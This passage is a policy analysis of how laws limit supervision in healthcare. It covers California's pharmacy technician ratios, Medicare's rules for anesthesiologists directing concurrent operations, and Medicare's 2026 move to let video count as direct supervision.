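California had one of the strictest rules in the country. A pharmacy with one pharmacist could have only one technician, and a pharmacy with more could have up to two per pharmacist. Hospitals, prisons and some other settings had separate rules, and technicians who did only clerical work did not count toward the limit. In 2023 the legislature let specially trained technicians give vaccines and collect samples for tests if a second technician was there to help the pharmacist. A pharmacy with one pharmacist, normally limited to one technician, therefore needed a second when the first was doing this work.

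Chain drugstores had tried for years to loosen the rule. The California Legislature's *Background Paper for the California State Board of Pharmacy* (2025) lists four failed bills since 2017 that proposed limits of three to six technicians per pharmacist. One would have allowed the higher limit only with an agreement between the employer and the pharmacists' union. The issue returned in 2025, during the periodic review that the legislature must complete before renewing the pharmacy board.

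The board had surveyed pharmacists in March 2024 and received more than 4,510 replies. Pharmacists in all kinds of roles agreed that one technician per pharmacist was too few, and most of those answering about pharmacies outside hospitals thought two was right. About one in 11 of California's roughly 50,700 licensed pharmacists replied, and those with strong views were probably more likely to do so, but the survey did ask the people who would do the supervising.

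The pharmacy chains wanted no limit. In a letter to legislators, *Joint Sunset Review Oversight Hearing* (2025), the National Association of Chain Drug Stores counted 24 states and the District of Columbia without a limit. It argued that a pharmacist with more help can spend less time on routine tasks and more on advising patients. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, whose members are the regulators, has also recommended abolishing ratios.

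Pharmacists' representatives objected because they feared that chains would replace pharmacists with technicians, who earn much less. With six technicians on duty, a pharmacy needed three pharmacists at a ratio of two technicians each, but only two at a ratio of three. They also argued that pharmacists were already overworked and that each extra technician meant more work to check. UNAC/UHCP, the health workers' union, objected that supervising four technicians would greatly increase the risk of serious medication errors (Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development, 2025).

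Both sides could be right about workload, because the effect depends on how the employer uses the extra technicians. Suppose a pharmacist checks 300 prescriptions in a ten-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each. If two more technicians take over telephone calls and insurance problems, the pharmacist may have more than two minutes. If the technicians instead allow the shop to fill 450 prescriptions, the pharmacist has 80 seconds for each. The chains assume the first outcome and the union assumes the second, but a limit on technicians does not determine which happens.

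Assembly Bill 1503 would originally have allowed four technicians per pharmacist, but a late amendment listed in an analysis for the California Legislature reduced this to three. The same round of amendments removed a requirement for chain pharmacies to schedule enough pharmacists with overlapping shifts when they offered services beyond dispensing and vaccination. A coalition of community pharmacies had complained that the requirement would mean paying for two pharmacists. The chains were therefore allowed fewer technicians than first proposed, but they avoided a rule that would have limited each pharmacist's workload more directly.

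Three is a maximum. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *The Script* (2026) explains that the pharmacist-in-charge, who is legally responsible for the pharmacy, must decide the appropriate ratio within that limit and provide enough staff to prevent fatigue and distraction that could keep a pharmacist from working safely. When the pharmacist-in-charge is away, a pharmacist on duty may adjust staffing to the workload.

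This arrangement gives the decision to someone who knows the shop but is often an employee of the company that wants to cut costs. To address this, the April 2025 version of the bill ordered the board to write rules protecting the pharmacist-in-charge from "inappropriate pressure or coercion" by owners and managers. Since 2022 the board has also been able to seek larger penalties when a chain's own policy causes a violation. By the time of the review, it had issued 195 citations under its new powers over chains, and recipients appealed the vast majority of them.

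The California State Board of Pharmacy, which regulates hospital pharmacies separately, heard reasons from hospital speakers to doubt that one ratio could suit every task. Its *Licensing Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record a June hearing at which Janjri Desai of Stanford Health Care suggested different ratios for different settings. She also wanted a clearer definition of supervision, since barcode scanners now do some of the checking and some technicians check one another's work. Rita Shane of Cedars-Sinai Medical Center thought technicians who handle medicines might need a different ratio from those who support safety projects. A technician who spoke preferred the existing limit.

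Doug O'Brien of Kaiser Permanente told the committee that barcode scanning, electronic tags and similar tools had halved reported medication errors in its hospitals. If machines catch the simple mistakes, a pharmacist may be able to supervise more technicians safely. But that figure measures the effect of the equipment, not of the ratio, and it came from a large organisation that could afford the equipment. An independent pharmacy that still checks by eye would not have the same safety margin under a higher limit.

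### Whether pharmacy ratios improve safety

The chain drugstores' association told California that "no evidence exists to suggest that ratios improve patient safety" and that states without ratios had reported no safety problems. Broughel and Yatsyshina were more cautious in a study published through the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. They found little or no academic evidence that the public needs ratios for its protection, and wrote that pharmacies in states without them do not appear to be less safe.

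Removing the ratios could still do harm, even though evidence that they help is lacking. Broughel and Yatsyshina compared the states' rules, not their rates of dispensing errors, so their study cannot show whether pharmacies became more dangerous after a state dropped its limit. Dispensing errors are also recorded less reliably than the deaths used in the nursing studies, because a patient who gets the wrong dose may never notice, and a pharmacy that notices may have little reason to tell anyone.

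At least seven states raised, relaxed or suspended their limits during the pandemic. California temporarily allowed three technicians per pharmacist, the limit it has now made permanent. Broughel and Yatsyshina saw no sign of greater risk to patients. But the pandemic also changed what pharmacies did, which staff were off sick and how many people visited, so even a careful study would struggle to isolate the effect of the ratio.

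The case for strict limits is no better supported. UNAC/UHCP gave the Senate committee no error rates either, and a strict limit could itself cause errors if a pharmacist without help has to answer the phone while checking a prescription. Broughel and Yatsyshina also imply that pharmacists face unusual restrictions by asking whether states regulate how many nurses or medical assistants a physician may oversee. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because several states have limited how many physician assistants or nurse practitioners a physician may supervise.

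California may eventually provide a better test. It raised its limit in January 2026 and requires pharmacies to report medication errors. Researchers could compare pharmacies that hired more technicians with those that did not, if the reports go back far enough to show each pharmacy's errors before the change. They would also need to know how many prescriptions each pharmacist checked, since a pharmacy that doubled its volume could make more errors in total but fewer per prescription.

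Minnesota may remove its limit before any such study exists. A pharmacist there may supervise three technicians, or four if at least one is nationally certified. A pharmacist-in-charge can ask the board for permission to exceed the limit by explaining how patients will stay safe, and the request is approved automatically unless the board refuses it within 90 days. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4966* (2026) would abolish the limit and the waiver process, and forbid the board to set any ratio. The House referred the bill to a committee in April 2026, and FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HF 4966* (2026), listed no further action by the end of June.

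The Minnesota bill keeps the rule that technicians work under a pharmacist's "personal and direct supervision" and that the pharmacist is responsible for all their work. Unlike the laws in Washington and California, it does not specify who decides how many technicians are too many. In a chain pharmacy, the employer would probably decide, so a pharmacist could become responsible for the mistakes of eight technicians without having any say in the number.

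A cap on the number of people supervised protects the supervisor's attention only if the law also limits how much work those people produce or requires enough time to check it. If the law lets the supervisor choose a lower number, it must also protect that choice from the employer.

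## Naming the tasks a supervisor must do in person: anesthesia

A California physician may supervise eight physician assistants without having to do anything at a particular time in the assistants' working day. To receive Medicare's standard payment for overseeing other people's anesthetics, however, an anesthesiologist may direct no more than four operations at once and must carry out seven tasks for every patient. Some of those tasks take place at the operating table, so they can limit an anesthesiologist to fewer than four operations at once.

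Someone stays with the patient throughout an operation to give the anesthetic. In American hospitals that person is often a nurse anesthetist, a registered nurse with further training and certification in anesthesia. It may also be a resident or an anesthesiologist assistant, who has about two years of specialized training and always works under an anesthesiologist. Medicare calls the oversight of these people medical direction if the anesthesiologist covers no more than four operations at once and does all seven required tasks. These are conditions of payment, so an anesthesiologist who takes on a fifth operation is paid less but does not break a licensing law.

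### The seven tasks

The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings* (1995), has applied in its present form since January 1999. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, fills in some details in *Payment for Moderate Sedation Services* (2017), an update to the manual that Medicare's claims contractors follow.

| Task for each patient | Where the anesthesiologist has to be |
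|---|---|
| Examine and evaluate the patient beforehand | With the patient |
| Prescribe the anesthesia plan | No set place |
| Take part in the most demanding parts of the plan, including induction and emergence if applicable | In the operating room |
| Ensure that a qualified person does the rest | No set place |
| Monitor the anesthetic at frequent intervals | With the patient for some of the monitoring |
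| Remain present and available for emergencies | Close enough to treat one immediately |
| Provide any care needed after anesthesia | With the patient |

Induction is the start of general anesthesia, when the patient loses consciousness, and emergence is when the patient wakes. An anesthesiologist can take part in only one induction or emergence at a time, but one who stays near the operating rooms can be available for emergencies involving any of four patients. Medicare's three general levels of supervision, which apply to other services, mainly concern how near the supervisor must be.

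The duty to monitor is the vaguest, since neither the regulation nor the manual specifies how many minutes may pass between visits. An anesthesiologist who visited each of four rooms for two minutes every 15 minutes would spend more than half the time on these visits. Visiting every 30 minutes would take about a quarter of the time, and either schedule might count as frequent.

A list of tasks can also go out of date. An older version of the manual, *Payment Conditions for Anesthesiology Services*, explains that Medicare once required anesthesiologists to take part in induction and emergence for every patient, because general anesthesia was then the usual method. Later, more patients had regional anesthesia, which numbs part of the body, or monitored care without general anesthesia. From 1999 Medicare required anesthesiologists to be present at induction and emergence only where those steps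 applied.

The anesthesiologist must personally record that they examined the patient, were present for the most demanding parts and provided the care afterwards. The manual lets doctors in the same practice divide the work, so that one examines patients before surgery while another directs the anesthetics, as long as the record identifies both. It does not mention dividing inductions and emergences this way.

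While directing anesthesia, an anesthesiologist ordinarily cannot treat other patients, but the manual allows some exceptions. The anesthesiologist may deal with a short emergency nearby, give an epidural for labour pain, check on an obstetric patient from time to time, receive the next surgical patients, see patients in the recovery room and handle scheduling. Medical direction ends if the anesthesiologist leaves the area for more than a short time or spends a long time on one emergency. Even if that emergency is life-threatening, patients in the other rooms have no one directing their care in the meantime.

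### How Medicare counts overlapping operations

Medicare counts an operation from the time someone begins preparing the patient for anesthesia in the operating room until the patient can safely go into postoperative care. Examining the next patient therefore does not add to the count. Operations on patients with other insurance also count, because they take up just as much of the anesthesiologist's attention.

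The count for each operation is the largest number of operations the anesthesiologist was directing at any moment while it was under way. The older manual gives an example with five operations, and the table adds the time-weighted average number running during each one.

| Operation | Anesthesia time | Medicare's count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8:00 to 8:20 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 8:10 to 8:45 | 2 | 1.7 |
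| C | 8:30 to 9:15 | 3 | 1.8 |
| D | 9:00 to 12:00 | 3 | 1.3 |
| E | 9:10 to 9:55 | 3 | 2.1 |

Operations C, D and E overlapped for only five minutes, from 9:10 to 9:15, but Medicare counts three concurrent operations for the whole of D, which lasted three hours and was the only one running for the last two.

The same method makes the limit of four very strict. According to *Back to basics learn how anesthesia service categories impact billing*, from AAPC, a trade body for medical billing staff, a fifth operation that overlaps by even a minute changes the payment category. An anesthesiologist with four operations running must therefore wait until one has fully ended before anyone begins preparing a fifth patient. Because any overlap counts, an inspector doesn't have to decide how much is too much. California similarly bars hospitals from averaging their nurse ratios over a shift.

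### Three rooms starting at the same time

Many operating rooms start their first case of the day at the same time, so the tasks an anesthesiologist must do in person overlap. Suppose one anesthesiologist directs three rooms, all three patients are ready for induction at 7:35, and each induction requires the anesthesiologist's presence for ten minutes. The first room starts at once, the second at 7:45 and the third at 7:55. The delays total 30 minutes, and during each one a surgeon, a nurse anesthetist and other staff wait.

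The total delay would be 10 minutes with two rooms and 60 with four. In general, the total delay for *n* rooms scheduled to start together is 10 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 minutes, which grows faster than the number of rooms. If the first induction is difficult and takes 25 minutes, the third room starts 35 minutes late. A hospital can avoid the ordinary delays by starting the rooms ten minutes apart. It could also let the nurse anesthetists begin without the anesthesiologist, who would then miss a required task for two of the three patients.

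Emergences are harder to schedule because nobody knows exactly when a surgeon will finish. Suppose each patient's emergence is equally likely to begin at any point in the same hour, independently of the others, and again needs ten minutes of the anesthesiologist's time. The chance that no two overlap is (1 − (*n* − 1)*d*/*T*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of rooms, *d* is the ten minutes and *T* is the hour. For two rooms this is (1 − 1/6)², or 69%, so the chance of an overlap is 31%. It rises to 70% with three rooms and 94% with four.

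If the endings are spread over two hours instead, the chances of a collision fall to 16%, 42% and 68%. The model is simplified, since real operations differ in length and seldom all end in the same period. But it shows why a supervisor within a limit of four may still be unable to do every required task in person. A collision need not harm anyone, because a nurse anesthetist can often keep a patient asleep for a few more minutes, although this lengthens the anesthetic and ties up the room.

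Hospitals can estimate such overlaps from their own records. *Feasibility of Anesthesiologists Giving Nurse Anesthetists 30-Minute Lunch Breaks* (Titler and Dexter, 2022) examines a related problem at the University of Iowa. An anesthesiologist who takes over one room during a break cannot attend an induction in another, so managers need to know when all of their rooms are likely to be in the middle of surgery. The researchers used 95,146 cases from three years to estimate a time that each operation was 95% likely to exceed. They looked for periods when two or three rooms in sequence would all still be in surgery, and compared their estimates with 30,987 cases from the following year. A regulator could use similar data to check whether a proposed list of tasks is feasible at a given ratio before making the list compulsory.

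### Whether patients do worse when more operations overlap

Burns and colleagues, in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), measured patient outcomes when anesthesiologists covered different numbers of operations at once. They began with 866,453 adults who had major surgery, other than heart surgery, at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They used the times anesthesiologists signed in and out of each operation to calculate the time-weighted average number of operations each patient's anesthesiologist was covering.

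The researchers then matched patients with similar health, operations and hospitals, which left 578,815 patients in four groups. In one group, of 48,555 patients, the anesthesiologist covered only one operation. The main results compare the other three groups on how often patients died within 30 days or had any of six kinds of major complication, such as heart or breathing problems, bleeding or infection.

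| Average operations covered | Patients | Death or major complication | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | 1 (reference) |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) |

Compared with patients in the group with the lightest coverage, those in the middle group had two more deaths or major complications per 1,000, and those in the heaviest had about seven more. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* reports that the odds were 10% higher in the heaviest group than in the middle one. The larger rise from the middle group to the heaviest could mean that the harm accelerates as operations are added, but three groups are too few to locate a threshold.

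Every patient in the study had an anesthesiologist within Medicare's limit of four, so the higher risk appeared at levels of coverage that Medicare accepts. Medicare's count also understates how busy the group with the heaviest coverage was. An anesthesiologist who directs four operations at once for only a short part of a long operation may average fewer than two, just as operation D had a count of three and an average of 1.3. An anesthesiologist can average more than three only by having four operations running for much of the time.

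The study's outcome combines deaths with complications, which are more common, so the 15% increase in the odds does not mean that 15% more patients died. It identified complications from hospital discharge diagnosis codes, which are less reliable than death records. As in the nursing studies, shortages of other staff on the same days could make the effect look too large, and extra attention for the sickest patients could make it look too small.

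The study did not record whether anesthesiologists completed the seven tasks. Patients in the heaviest group may have done worse because their anesthesiologist missed an induction, responded late to falling blood pressure or was tired. The results therefore support a limit on overlap but cannot show whether the list of tasks prevents harm. The study also included few operations in which residents were heavily involved, and none in which the anesthesiologist gave the anesthetic alone or covered more than four operations.

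Some of the people discussing the study have a professional or commercial interest in its subject. Burns and his colleague Sachin Kheterpal are anesthesiologists, whose profession would gain work if each anesthesiologist covered fewer rooms. In May 2023, *JAMA Surgery* published three letters about the study, all titled *Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio and Surgical Outcome*, by Dutton, Tsai and Hudson; Hermanides, Schober and Avis; and Niño, Raffán and Madrid. Kheterpal, Burns and Mashour replied. Dutton works for US Anesthesia Partners, an anesthesia company that would need more anesthesiologists if each covered fewer rooms.

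In the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload*, Kheterpal says that covering four rooms "should be reserved for situations where we think it's safe", and that more research is needed to confirm the results. He suggests that addressing the differences in care could prevent adverse events for "hundreds of thousands of patients". The study's figures make that look too high. If seven fewer patients per 1,000 had adverse events, preventing them for even 100,000 patients would require moving more than 14 million from the heaviest coverage to the lightest. A smaller benefit would still matter to a hospital, which needs three anesthesiologists to cover 12 rooms at four rooms each, and six at two rooms each.

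### What a missed task or a fifth operation costs

Medicare pays for anesthesia by the unit. Each type of operation has a fixed number of base units, every 15 minutes adds one time unit, and Medicare multiplies the total by a local dollar rate. A two-hour operation with seven base units comes to 15 units. An anesthesiologist who gives the anesthetic alone is paid for all 15, while under medical direction the anesthesiologist and the nurse anesthetist are each paid for 7.5.

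When an anesthesiologist oversees more than four operations at once, Medicare classes the work as medical supervision instead of medical direction. It then pays only three base units per operation, plus one time unit if the anesthesiologist proves they were present at induction. If all the operations are like the one above, the anesthesiologist's payment changes as follows.

| Operations at once | Units per operation | Anesthesiologist's total |
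|---|---|---|
| 1, done alone | 15 | 15 |
| 2, directed | 7.5 | 15 |
| 3, directed | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 4, directed | 7.5 | 30 |
| 5, supervised | 3 or 4 | 15 or 20 |

An anesthesiologist who takes on a fifth operation therefore loses a third to a half of the total payment, which is a strong reason to stop at four. But the payment also gives anesthesiologists a reason to reach four, because they earn twice as much with four operations as with two. Before 1994, Medicare reduced the base units for each operation by 10% when two overlapped, 25% when three did and 40% when four did, so the payment per operation fell with each added room. The present rule has no such reduction, even though the complication rate in the Burns study rose most between the two groups with the heaviest coverage.

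Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from one of Medicare's claims contractors, classifies any case as medical supervision if the anesthesiologist did not perform all seven tasks. The manual is stricter about leaving the area for too long, and bars contractors from paying an anesthesiologist who does so any fee for directing the operations.

However, a practice can often avoid these losses because nurse anesthetists do not always need medical direction. CMS's *Medicare NCCI Policy Manual* (2024) states that Medicare allows them to work independently, or under an anesthesiologist or the practitioner performing the operation. A nurse anesthetist working without medical direction bills under a separate code and receives full payment instead of half. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Payment for the services of CRNAs* caps the dollar rate for this work at the rate for an anesthesiologist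 working alone.

A practice that employs both kinds of staff can therefore receive the same total with or without medical direction. With it, the practice receives 7.5 units each for the anesthesiologist and the nurse anesthetist, and without it, up to 15 for the nurse anesthetist. If the anesthesiologist misses an induction or opens a fifth room, the practice can bill the affected operations as undirected, which don't have to meet the limit of four or the list of tasks. An anesthesiologist who works for a separate company loses more when an operation is billed as undirected, because the whole payment goes to the nurse anesthetist or the nurse's employer. The limit is also harder to avoid for anesthesiologist assistants, who always work under an anesthesiologist.

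An undirected category is useful because some hospitals have no anesthesiologist, and their patients still need surgery. It also lets an anesthesiologist who misses a task report that honestly, when they might otherwise sign a false record. Hospitals remain answerable, because eCFR's *Condition of participation* requires a hospital's anesthesia service to have a qualified doctor in charge and makes the service responsible for all the anesthesia given there.

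The drawback is that the bill contains little information about the supervision a patient received. An undirected claim looks the same whether the hospital had no anesthesiologist or had one who did six of the seven tasks. Researchers who use claims to compare directed with undirected care are therefore comparing billing choices as well as kinds of supervision.

### Checking that the tasks were done

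Billing the directed rate for a task that the anesthesiologist did not do is a false claim on public money, but it is hard to detect because the main evidence is a record that only the anesthesiologist may write. A box ticked after the operation shows that the anesthesiologist claims to have been present at emergence, and an auditor who reads the record a year later usually has little other evidence.

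CMS instructs its contractors to look for anesthesiologists who seem to have directed too many operations at once, and to periodically review a sample of claims for four or fewer. The contractors may ask for the names of the procedures and the anesthetists. An anesthesiologist who cannot supply the documents must attach them to every later claim before Medicare pays. These checks are better at catching anesthesiologists who direct more than four operations at once than those who miss an induction. Claims give only the total minutes of anesthesia, but the start and end times in the anesthesia records would show whether operations overlapped.

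Timed electronic records could expose some false attestations too. If three rooms each recorded an induction from 7:35 to 7:45 and the same anesthesiologist attested to being present throughout all three, at least two of the attestations would be false. An auditor could find such cases by comparing one anesthesiologist's records across rooms, but not by reviewing one patient at a time. The comparison would not catch an anesthesiologist who skipped an induction when no others were under way, unless a door badge or similar record showed who was in the room.

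Even accurate records show only that the anesthesiologist was present, not how well they supervised. Dexter, Hindman and colleagues (2024), in *Patient and Operational Factors Do Not Substantively Affect the Annual Departmental Quality*, analysed eight years of daily ratings of anesthesiologists' supervision at one hospital, each based on nine items. The department's yearly scores hardly depended on which patients it treated or how it organised the work, which suggests that a hospital could use such ratings to track its supervision over time. The researchers caution that studies have not shown a direct link between skills of this kind and patients' outcomes, partly because the samples have been too small.

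A drafter who lists the tasks a supervisor must do in person should estimate how often several will come due at once, and should choose tasks that leave a timed record written by someone or something other than the supervisor. The law also needs a separate limit for any work exempt from the list, because otherwise employers can avoid the cap by reclassifying work as exempt.

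## Deciding how near the supervisor must be: Medicare's general, direct and personal supervision

Medicare limits anesthesiologists to directing four operations at once and lists the tasks they must perform for each. For much of the other work that staff do on a physician's behalf, it instead specifies how near the physician must be. Until 2020, direct supervision, the middle of its three levels, required the physician to be in the same office suite as the patient. Since January 2026, Medicare has permanently let a live video link replace physical presence for most services at that level, so one physician can supervise in several places at once.

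### The three levels

The federal regulation on diagnostic tests defines these levels of supervision, and eCFR's *Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests* reproduces it as it stood in July 2026. Under general supervision, the physician has overall direction and control of the test but need not be present. The physician remains responsible for training the staff who do the test and for maintaining the equipment. A technologist who X-rays a wrist in the patient's home works under general supervision.

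Direct supervision requires the physician to be in the office suite and immediately available to help and direct throughout the service, but the physician need not be in the room. An example is a CT scan with contrast, an injected fluid that makes organs and blood vessels easier to see. Contrast occasionally causes a dangerous allergic reaction that someone has to treat within minutes.

Personal supervision requires the physician to be in the room throughout the test. The regulation doesn't name a test that needs it, but Medicare's separate anesthesia rule similarly requires the anesthesiologist to be in the operating room for induction.

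Medicare assigns each type of test a supervision level. The minimum is general supervision, but some tests need direct or personal supervision. A similar system applies to treatment in hospital outpatient departments, where the regulation published by GPO (2020) made general supervision the default and let Medicare assign a stricter level to particular services.

The required level of supervision can depend on the worker's training as well as the risk of the test. If a certified radiologist assistant performs a test that would normally require a physician in the room, direct supervision is enough where state law allows it. A nurse practitioner who performs a test within the limits of state law needs no supervisor under this rule. If supervision falls short of the required level, Medicare treats the test as not "reasonable and necessary" and does not pay for it.

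None of the three definitions limits how many people or tests one physician may supervise. A separate Medicare regulation, on independent testing facilities, has limited a physician giving general supervision to three sites. The definitions themselves restrict numbers only through how near the physician must be. A physician who must be in the room can supervise one room at a time. A physician who must be in the suite can supervise every room in it, so one physician could oversee six tests at once in a clinic with six testing rooms, but could not also cover a clinic across town.

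### How video came to count as presence

Medicare began accepting video for direct supervision on 31 March 2020, as a pandemic emergency measure. The physician had to be immediately reachable by live, two-way video. Telephone calls and secure messages did not count, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Extends Remote Supervision Flexibilities in CY 2025 Rule*. When the public health emergency ended, CMS kept the arrangement in place through 2024.

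In November 2024 CMS extended virtual direct supervision for another year and made it permanent only for work that a physician's staff routinely do and for one type of short office visit, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *CMS Finalizes Virtual Direct Supervision Extension and Rule Changes*. The next proposal, in July 2025, was much broader, covering more than 2,000 services according to DecisionHealth's *CMS expands direct supervision, ends facility limits for specific codes* (2025).

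CMS adopted the change on 31 October 2025 in its 2026 fee schedule. CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary CY 2026* describes a permanent definition of direct supervision that lets physicians or other authorised practitioners supervise through live audio and video. The definition covers contrast scans and, as Venable (2026) notes, cardiac and pulmonary rehabilitation. CMS made the same change for diagnostic tests in hospital outpatient departments.

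The main exception is surgery. Direct supervision must still be in person for procedures that Medicare pays for together with their follow-up care, which the fee schedule marks as 010 (minor procedures with 10 days of follow-up) or 090 (major procedures with 90 days). Reed Smith's *CMS Makes Permanent Virtual Direct Supervision for Diagnostic Tests* (2025) attributes this to patient safety and the need for someone on site who could intervene quickly in complex cases.

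This exception is easy to apply, because anyone can look up the code, but it depends more on how Medicare pays for care than on the danger to the patient. A minor procedure with ten days of follow-up needs a supervisor on site, while an injection of contrast does not, even though a severe reaction to it can become life-threatening within minutes. Personal supervision has not changed, so CMS could still require a physician in the room for any test it thought too risky for video. States can also be stricter, and Reed Smith notes that their laws may add conditions for contrast.

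### The arguments over access and payment

Medicare's main reason for the change was access to care. Under the old rule, a rural clinic with a physician on site two days a week could offer directly supervised services only on those days, but with video it could offer them every weekday. Staff can also remain in small towns while physicians work elsewhere. The American Medical Association's *Medicare telehealth policies advance in 2026 final rule* welcomed the change after six years of lobbying for better telehealth rules. This fits the association's opposition to practice without a physician, since video supervision keeps a physician in charge and lets that physician cover more staff.

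Medicare pays nurse practitioners and physician assistants 85% of the physician's rate when they bill under their own name. It pays the full rate if the service is "incident to" a physician's care, meaning that the physician first saw the patient about the problem and then directly supervised the follow-up. Morgan Lewis' *Virtual Direct Supervision Allowed for 'Incident to' Medicare Billing* (2026) reports some opponents' objection that remote supervision could obscure the part these practitioners play. CMS replied that "the benefits of increased flexibility and access outweigh potential attribution issues".

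Practices have a financial reason to spread one physician across many clinics. Suppose a practice has five clinics, each with one nurse practitioner who provides $2,000 a day of follow-up care that qualifies for the full rate. The practice gains $300 a day over the 85% rate if a physician is present at only one clinic, and $1,500 if the same physician is available by video to all five. Some of that money may pay for clinics that would otherwise close, but the practice receives it even on days when the physician has nothing to do.

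CMS requires supervisors to use their professional judgment, case by case, to decide whether video is suitable. A physician who owns the practice earns more by covering more clinics, and one employed by a company may have little say in how many clinics the company assigns. California's pharmacy law is meant to protect a pharmacist's staffing decisions from pressure by the owner, but CMS's instruction includes no such protection for physicians.

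### What is known about safety

No published study appears to compare patients whose supervisor was on site with patients whose supervisor was on video, and no one appears to have counted how many sites each remote physician covers. Medicare had accepted video for nearly six years before making it permanent, which was long enough to collect both kinds of data. The reasons Morgan Lewis reports for the decision concern access and flexibility and include no measured effect on patients.

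The most detailed evidence is a single case, reported in *Telemedicine-guided management of iodinated contrast media-associated anaphylaxis* (Soni, Beger and Ji, 2026). A 63-year-old woman had a CT scan at a community imaging centre while a physician supervised by video. She received contrast at 11:07 and about two minutes later began to itch and break out in hives. The technologist stopped the scan and set off an emergency alert at 11:10:35. About 20 seconds later the physician was speaking to the people in the room.

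The woman's blood pressure had fallen to 70/47 and she was struggling to breathe. The physician told the staff to inject epinephrine, the main treatment for a severe allergic reaction, give her oxygen and keep her airway open. She had a second injection at 11:15. An ambulance crew arrived at 11:18, and the physician stayed on the call until the crew left with her at 11:22. She spent about a day on a ventilator in hospital and went home without neurological damage.

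The video link worked quickly, but the outcome also depended on the technologist and the centre's equipment. The physician had been connected to the centre since the start of the day, yet it was the technologist who noticed the reaction. Roughly a minute and a half passed between the first symptoms and the alert, several times longer than the connection took. The technologist had completed a physician-led course on contrast reactions, and the centre had epinephrine auto-injectors to hand. Without that training and equipment, the result could have been worse even with the same video link.

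One successful case is little evidence of how often remote supervision succeeds, and physicians are probably more willing to publish successes than failures. The report acknowledges that a single case cannot show whether remote help from Ji, the supervising physician, changed the outcome.

A physician on site does not guarantee good treatment either. Soni and colleagues cite a survey in which 253 radiologists explained how they would treat a severe contrast reaction. None gave the ideal answer, and 17% would have given an overdose of epinephrine. In a simulation, 58% of the radiology residents, fellows and faculty made a mistake in giving the drug. In another simulation, auto-injectors took 39 seconds on average, compared with 109 seconds for drawing up and injecting the drug by hand, and led to one error instead of 11. These studies suggest that the equipment and training at the site may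 matter as much as where the physician is, although the simulations did not involve real patients.

### Being reachable and paying attention

The rule is somewhat unclear about what a remote supervisor must do. ICD10monitor's *2026 Proposed Physician Fee Schedule*, a commentary on the proposal, takes the lenient view that a supervisor only needs to be able to communicate by video and never has to make a call. On this reading, a physician with a smartphone can supervise all day without looking at it. The imaging centre in the case report was stricter and kept a session open from morning. The regulation refers to "virtual presence", which suggests more than carrying a phone, but it also defines direct supervision largely by immediate availability, which the phone arguably provides.

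Suppose one physician is available by video to five clinics. At 10:00 a patient at the first clinic has a severe reaction to contrast, and the physician spends 11 minutes on the call, as in the Texas company's case. At 10:04 a nurse at the second clinic calls about a patient with chest pain during cardiac rehabilitation. The physician can answer within seconds, but only by leaving the first patient or dividing attention between two emergencies.

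All four clinics lost their supervisor at 10:00, four minutes before the second clinic needed one, and staff at the other three may not have known. Direct supervision requires the supervisor to be immediately available throughout the service, so on a strict reading every service then under way at the four clinics would be unsupervised. A physician in a single office suite can also be busy with another patient, but staff there can see this, knock on the door or look for a colleague. Under Medicare's manual for anesthesia, medical direction ends when the anesthesiologist spends a long time on one emergency, but the definition of direct supervision has no equivalent provision.

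How often two clinics call at the same time depends on what they call about. The American College of Radiology estimates that about 0.04% of contrast injections cause a severe allergic-like reaction. If each of the five clinics scans two patients an hour with contrast, the other four will give about 1.5 injections during an 11-minute emergency at the first. The chance that one of those injections causes a severe reaction is about 1 in 1,700. If milder reactions are included, the college's estimate rises to 0.6% of injections, and the chance of a second reaction rises to a little under 1%. For contrast emergencies alone, covering five clinics looks fairly safe, provided staff at each one can start treatment themselves.

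Ordinary questions overlap much more often. Suppose each of the five clinics needs the physician for six minutes of every hour, at unpredictable times. When one clinic calls, the chance that the physician is already busy with another is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The chance would be 10% with two clinics and 61% with ten. If two physicians shared ten clinics, both would be busy for only 23% of calls, even though the ratio is still five clinics per physician. A rule that fixes the ratio without requiring a backup would treat one physician covering five clinics and two physicians sharing ten as equally safe.

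These figures count only the calls that staff make. A remote physician, such as one supervising physician assistants by telephone, cannot help with a problem that nobody at the clinic has recognised. An on-site physician may notice a pale patient or hear an alarm, but no one seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Medicare's second thoughts about distant supervision

Medicare has had more trouble with general supervision, which never required the physician to be nearby. Devices in patients' homes can send readings such as blood pressure to a medical practice, whose staff review them under a practitioner's general supervision. Many practices have contracted this work out to other companies. National Law Review's *CMS Finalizes Remote Monitoring Guardrails for 2027* reports that CMS adopted new restrictions on remote monitoring in November 2026, citing findings by the health department's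 inspector general and concerns about program integrity.

From 2027 the billing practitioner must discuss the monitoring with the patient at a face-to-face visit, in person or by video, before it begins. From 2029 Medicare will pay only if the staff are direct employees of the practitioner or the practice, though they may still work from anywhere. Until then, CMS says the practitioner must keep "meaningful involvement" in outsourced monitoring and should not bill for services without it.

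None of these conditions limits how many patients or staff one practitioner may oversee. CMS expects employment to give the practitioner more control over the staff. This is plausible because a practice can more easily train and dismiss its own workers. But a practitioner with 2,000 monitored patients and ten employees could meet every condition and still have no time to look at the readings.

A rule that accepts remote availability should limit how many sites one person covers at a time and require a named backup for when that person is busy. It should also require a log of calls and response times, because a roster of available supervisors does not show whether they were paying attention.

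## Loosening supervision as competence is shown: medical residents

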